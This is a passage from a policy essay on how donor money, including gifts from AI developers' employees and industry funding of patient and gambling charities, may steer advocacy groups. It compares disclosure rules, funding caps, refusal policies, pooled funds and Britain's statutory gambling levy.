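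SB 1119 does not include the broad ban that Common Sense first wanted. Legislators did adopt a four-year ban on making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16 (Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026)). OpenAI had a partnership with the toymaker Mattel, so that ban could affect its business.

California therefore ended up with a law that was stricter in some ways than the merged initiative, less than a year after Newsom vetoed a conditional ban. OpenAI may have helped by supporting audits that other companies disliked. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, also campaigned for the law, and legislators named it after him. Public anger over such deaths could have produced a similar law without OpenAI's support, or a stricter one if Common Sense had kept its original demands.

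The case applies only partly to AI safety as a whole. Chatbots had already harmed identifiable children, whose parents could testify and sue. Many established groups did not need OpenAI's money and quickly noticed what the merger had removed. A campaign for licences or a halt has fewer independent groups behind it, so if one of them compromised, it might meet less resistance.

### Predictions for the next five years

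The writer who described selection through a shared outlook also proposed ways to test the concern by early 2031. If it is right, money from Anthropic shares should supply more than 40 percent of funding for AI safety non-profits, and groups that have recommended binding limits on developers should grow more slowly than AI safety funding overall. METR, which tests AI models, should grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it finds large government or other non-industry funding. The writer would concede being wrong if non-industry sources supplied more than half of the money and groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

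The 40 percent figure would measure how much AI safety groups depend on one source of wealth, not whether their agenda has narrowed. Anthropic's employees could supply half of all funding and still give much of it to campaigns for a halt. To test the prediction, researchers would need to trace each group's income to its original donors. Foundations' tax returns would help, but it may be unclear whose money is in a grant from a pooled fund. Researchers would also have to decide whether to count grants from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune comes mainly from Facebook but who also invested in Anthropic.

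The thresholds also overlap. If Anthropic shares supplied 41 percent of the money, non-industry donors 52 percent and other companies 7 percent, this split would both confirm the prediction and meet the funding half of the test for its failure.

The prediction about groups that want binding limits comes closest to measuring remedy share, but "binding limits" needs a narrower definition. Anthropic now supports some binding limits, so a group that wants compulsory audits could grow quickly while groups that want a halt shrink. Researchers should record which groups already supported licences, limits on computing power or a halt before the new money arrived, and track those groups separately.

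Comparing each group's growth with the average is also misleading. Suppose ten groups have $1m each and one of them receives another $10m. Total funding doubles, and the other nine grow more slowly than average whatever they campaign for. It would be better to compare the median growth of groups that favour restrictive remedies with that of other groups of similar size. Researchers would also need to know which groups applied for money and which refused it, because a group that turns down money from developers' employees may grow slowly by choice.

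The METR prediction is the least useful. METR already refuses money from AI companies and their executives, so slow growth could result from its own policy. If METR grew quickly with government money, the prediction's exception would keep that growth from counting against it. The writer acknowledges that METR could succeed or struggle for unrelated reasons, and one organisation is too few for a test.

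None of the predictions would detect steering, because that requires evidence of what groups asked for before and after they received money. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 offers a starting point, because its date did not depend on any one group's position. Researchers could record now what groups demand and how much they spend on each remedy, then compare groups that receive gifts from Anthropic's employees with similar groups that do not. Both would face the same AI incidents and changes of government. If the funded groups dropped demands for licences or a halt more often than the others, steering would become a more likely explanation, particularly if they had not been moving away from those demands before they received the money.

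## Rules that limit a donor's influence

An advocacy group can limit a company's influence by publishing the gift, capping its size, or letting someone independent decide who receives the money. It can also refuse the gift. Governments can go further and make companies pay a levy that public bodies distribute. Most of these safeguards are better at stopping a company from telling a group what to say than at stopping it from funding a group that already agrees with it.

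### Disclosure

Disclosure leaves companies free to give and groups free to accept, so it works only if someone reads the information and acts on it. A group may be less willing to change its position for a donor if its members will find out about the gift. Disclosure doesn't stop companies from funding groups that already agree with them, but an official who knows that a company funded most of its supporters can give less weight to how many there are. Bertrand and colleagues warned that officials can't make this adjustment when grants are hidden.

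US law requires more disclosure of payments to doctors than of payments to patient groups. Hennessy and colleagues explain that the federal Open Payments programme requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals. The programme does not cover patient groups, so a company could give a group $1 million without reporting it there, though the grant would appear on a tax return if it came from the company's foundation.

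In Europe the main rule is the drug industry's own disclosure code. Companies often publish their payments on their own websites, which makes the sums hard to add up. Researchers who compared companies' disclosures with charity records in the UK found that both companies and patient groups under-reported the payments.

Many recipients do not disclose their industry funding. In the studies that Khabsa and colleagues reviewed, a median of 29 percent of groups with industry funding acknowledged it on their websites. Even when disclosure is required, some groups do not fully comply. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, required its patient-group advisers to name their donors and give each donor's share of their budget. Fewer than half of the 23 eligible groups did so in the required format, according to Public Citizen.

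People seem to be more open when they testify in person. Khabsa and colleagues describe two studies of patients and advocates who spoke at hearings where advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered new drugs. At hearings on cancer drugs, 31 of the 33 speakers with known financial ties declared them. At hearings on painkillers, speakers declared ties in 22 of the 28 appearances where researchers could show that the tie predated the hearing. In another 15 appearances, the researchers found financial ties but could not tell whether they predated the hearing. If they all did, speakers declared their ties only about half the time.

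Disclosing a financial conflict did not make speakers at the painkiller hearings neutral. The odds of supporting approval were about six times as high for speakers who declared a conflict as for those who did not, though the sample was small and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 29. Most of the declared ties were travel expenses, and a company would naturally pay for patients who liked its drug to travel to the hearings.

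It is less clear whether the FDA's advisers took such funding into account. Cindy Pearson, a former head of the National Women's Health Network, watched their hearings for years. She recalls in the Lown Institute's *How some drug companies manipulate patient advocates* that funded patients' testimony had a strong effect, and that advisers said they did not want to be "mean". Her recollection does not show how the advisers voted, but it suggests that disclosing a tie might make little difference, because an adviser who allows for the funding still has to face a sick person asking for help.

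Disclosure can also backfire. Hennessy and colleagues warn that a group may think publishing a gift is all it needs to do about a conflict of interest. Companies can also use the disclosed information. Shai Mulinari and Piotr Ozieranski found marketing advice that recommended searching the Open Payments database for doctors whom rival companies had paid. A similar database of payments to patient groups might help companies choose which groups to fund.

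Outside investigations have had the strongest effects. In 2010, the American Pain Foundation got 90 percent of its funding from drug and device companies. It published guides that played down the dangers of opioids, and closed in 2012 after a US Senate committee asked about its ties to opioid makers. The closure ended a misleading campaign, but it also meant that people in chronic pain had one fewer organisation to speak for them when doctors began applying the CDC's opioid guideline too rigidly four years later.

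### Caps on industry money

A cap on industry funding lets a group accept company money while making sure the group could survive without it. The EU's former Executive Agency for Health and Consumers gave grants only to organisations that got less than 20 percent of their funding from industry.

A cap like this can limit selection as well as steering. In the earlier worked example, five groups that favoured remedy A had $1m each, and a company gave them $10m in total. Under a 20 percent cap, each group could accept just under $250,000, so the company could give them just under $1.25m in total. The share of spending on remedy B, which the company disliked, would fall from 50 percent to 44 percent, rather than to 25 percent without the cap.

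That calculation assumes that every group obeys the cap. The EU's limit applied only to groups that wanted the agency's grants, and many had reason to forgo them. Health Action International-Europe found that companies' share of patient groups' budgets rose from 47 percent in 2006 to 57 percent in 2008. A group with €57,000 from companies and €43,000 from elsewhere would have had to give up about €46,000 of the company money to qualify. The agency also had little means to detect groups that hid their industry money, and its guidelines on financial transparency specified no consequences for ignoring them.

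A limit on each donor is weaker than a limit on the whole industry. Under a 20 percent limit per donor, five drug companies could each supply 15 percent of a group's income, for a total of 75 percent. The group could risk offending one of them over the price of a single drug, but it could not easily support price controls that all five opposed.

A cap would also have reduced the largest known gift to AI safety advocacy, Anthropic's $40m to Public First Action. The group had about $60m from other donors, so a 20 percent cap would have let it accept just under $15m from Anthropic.

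### Refusing the money

Some AI organisations refuse money from developers. METR bans gifts from AI companies and their executives, and told Transformer in March 2026 that the ban also covers people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. As written, the rule might not cover a junior engineer at Anthropic, but METR said its practice had generally been much stricter. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses corporate gifts from developers of the most advanced AI and, for now, personal gifts from their employees.

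Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and MIRI had not published any policy on gifts from developers' employees, but that does not mean they accept such gifts. MIRI may be offered few of them because it wants a halt to work on superintelligence.

A group that refuses a donor's money cannot be threatened with losing it, but the donor can give the same money to a more agreeable group. For example, if METR and another evaluator each had $10m and only the other accepted a further $10m from developers' employees, METR's share of their combined budget would fall from half to a third.

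Money that an organization would refuse from a donor can also reach it through an intermediary. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on AI safety, has given money to Tarbell. If Anthropic employees contributed to one of Longview's funds, a later grant could include money that Tarbell would have refused from the employees themselves. To prevent this, Tarbell would have to ask Longview whose money funded each grant.

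Anthropic's safety policy has a similar gap. It requires outside reviewers of the company's safety claims to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A reviewer that depended on gifts from Anthropic's employees might satisfy that rule, since it would own no shares, but it could still lose donations by publishing a harsh review.

### Putting distance between donor and recipient

An unrestricted grant lets the group decide how to spend the money, but the donor still chooses whom to fund and whether to renew the grant. Sharon Batt, a bioethicist at Dalhousie University, said at the same event as Pearson that "if you start criticizing the company, you're not getting another grant".

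A multi-year grant delays the risk that a group will lose its funding for criticising its donor. A group guaranteed $1m a year for five years can criticise the donor in the first year and still pay its staff for four more. By the fifth year it is as exposed as a group with an annual grant. Longer grants may also make companies more careful to choose groups that already agree with them, because they cannot easily withdraw if a group changes its position.

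A pooled fund combines money from many donors and lets its managers choose the recipients. Donors usually give no instructions about individual grants, and a recipient may not know whose money it has received. The recipient therefore has little reason to please any particular donor.

Selection can persist under all of these rules if the managers share the donors' outlook. Suppose 80 groups ask a fund for money to campaign for AI audits and 20 ask for money to campaign for a halt, and the fund can support 50. A donor who works for an AI developer and thinks a halt would be a mistake would choose 50 of the audit groups. A manager with the same view would choose similarly without speaking to the donor. If the manager drew lots instead, the fund would support about 40 audit groups and 10 halt groups. Some steering may also persist under these rules, because groups can learn what the managers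 like and change their proposals to suit.

Pooling donations in a fund can narrow the choice of remedies more than separate gifts would. If ten employees each have $1m to give and one of them favours a halt, a campaign for a halt could receive $1m from separate gifts. If all ten give through a fund whose manager agrees with the other nine, that campaign gets nothing from them.

Transformer points out that if Anthropic's employees leave their decisions to Coefficient Giving, other donors cannot correct Coefficient's blind spots. A fund could instead divide its money between managers who disagree about a halt, or reserve some for proposals that most of its donors would reject. Either arrangement would directly change what gets funded, though it might also deter donors.

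### Britain's gambling levy

Britain no longer lets gambling operators choose who receives the money they must contribute to research, education or treatment. Under the old system, each operator had to give something but decided how much. From 2020 they had to choose recipients from a list kept by the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator. In 2022/23 they gave over £53m, according to the UK government's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy*. More than £46m of it went to GambleAware, a charity that paid for treatment and ran national campaigns to promote safer gambling.

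The government replaced this system more because of distrust of voluntary industry funding than to raise more money. Donations had already grown from about £10m in 2019 to about £50m in 2023, and the industry's trade association had offered more. But from April 2022 NHS England refused the £1.2m a year that GambleAware had been giving to NHS gambling clinics, because it was uneasy about voluntary funding from the industry. A minister told the UK Parliament in October 2023 that the NHS had ended its arrangements with all organisations that took money directly from operators, which made it harder to link NHS and charity services. The NHS's refusal helped make the case for changing the whole system.

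The compulsory levy began in April 2025. Most operators pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of their gross gambling yield, which is customers' stakes minus their winnings. An online operator with a yield of £100m pays £1.1m, regardless of what any charity says about it. The levy raised just under £120m in its first year, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*. Half goes to NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments for treatment. Another 30 percent goes to prevention, which the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) manages in England, and 20 percent to research, mostly through the public funding agency UK Research and Innovation.

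The levy also provides replacement funding for charities that agree to refuse industry money. Under OHID's *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026), charities that wanted a prevention grant had to promise to take no direct industry funding after 1 April 2026, apart from lottery money. They also had to review any materials and methods they had adopted while the industry or GambleAware was funding them. This review addresses donors' past influence, but it relies on charities to judge their own work.

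LabourList's opinion article *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) complained that, in the first round of grants, officials had turned down independent public health groups while approving charities that had built up reserves with industry money. Of the £25.4m that OHID provisionally awarded to 33 groups in April, 28 percent went to GamCare and YGAM, two charities that had run an education programme with £10m from the industry. Both had experience that newer groups lacked, so their success does not necessarily mean that officials favoured them unfairly.

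In November OHID added seven recipients, including Gambling with Lives, a charity founded by bereaved families that has campaigned for stricter gambling laws (Tupikova (2026), in *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). The charity's education programme, Chapter One, is due to receive £3.06m (Evans (2026), in *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*). GamCare and YGAM's share of the larger total fell to 18 percent.

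### The government as donor

The levy moves the choice of recipients from gambling operators to officials. The board that oversees the levy consists of government officials, and its chair comes from the culture department, which is also responsible for gambling policy (Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025)). In November 2026 the government rejected a House of Lords committee's call for a complete ban on gambling advertising, according to Vesti.bg's *Великобритания отхвърли призивите на Камарата на лордовете за пълна забрана на рекламата*. Nothing suggests that this decision affected any grant, but a charity that campaigns for the ban now has to seek money from the government that rejected it.

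Public money can also favour consumer-side remedies. A £1.4m Welsh prevention fund lists public awareness, community outreach and support for gamblers' families among the work it will pay for (NHS Wales' *Public Health Wales launches £1.4 million gambling harms prevention grants programme*). The list does not mention campaigns for laws that bind operators, though it is not exhaustive.

Another weakness of the levy is that its revenue rises and falls with gambling. If a strict law cut every operator's yield by a quarter, the levy would raise about £30m less. The incentive against supporting such a law is probably weak for any single charity, since its own grant would fall only slightly. Spain avoids the problem by paying for nearly all such work from general taxation. Hennessy and colleagues mention a broader objection, that taxes of this kind can distract governments from rules that would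 prevent the harm.

It is too early to know whether charities will ask for different remedies now that operators no longer pay them. The evidence that operators steered them before is mixed. The LabourList article argues that bookmakers used funded organisations to present gambling harm as a problem of individual behaviour. But GambleAware says it had long called for a compulsory levy, even though the levy led to its closure. SBC News' *GamCare banks 16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026) reports that England's care regulator found no evidence that the industry had influenced GamCare's services, but the regulator was judging treatment, not what GamCare asked legislators to do. The old system also did not prevent strict rules. In 2019 the government cut the maximum stake on betting-shop machines from £100 to £2.

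### The cost of doing without

GambleAware's trustees decided to close the charity by 31 March 2026 because public bodies were taking over its work. Jordan Lea, founder of the gambling charity Deal Me Out, warned that its closure and others to come could drive experienced people out of the field (SBC News, 2026). GamCare had a £16m reserve to protect its services during the change. Small organisations had less protection, and critics said the scoring of bids favoured single regional providers (Focus Gaming News, *Concerns raised over UK gambling levy rollout*). Days before GambleAware was due to close, the government invited charities to apply to a short-term fund it had set up in a hurry (Civil Society, *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m*, 2026).

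British gambling charities could apply for public money, but most groups that refuse industry funding have no such replacement. Hennessy and colleagues want patient groups to avoid company money where possible, but accept that it often pays for work nobody else would fund. They describe an Irish patient platform that gets two-thirds of its income from industry. If it refused that money and found no new donors, it would have to shrink to a third of its size or close.

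When an advocacy group shrinks because it refuses industry money, it can do less to promote the remedies it supports, including those the donors dislike. If the American Diabetes Association had refused drug companies' money and cut its policy staff as a result, the campaign for Medicare price negotiation might have been weaker.

In AI safety, evaluators lose more by refusing developers' money than campaigners for a halt do, because those campaigners can expect little from developers anyway. If METR and similar organisations could not replace the money they turned down, evaluators with closer ties to developers would carry out more of the audits. Governments might then require audits but have too few independent auditors for the audits to be worth much.
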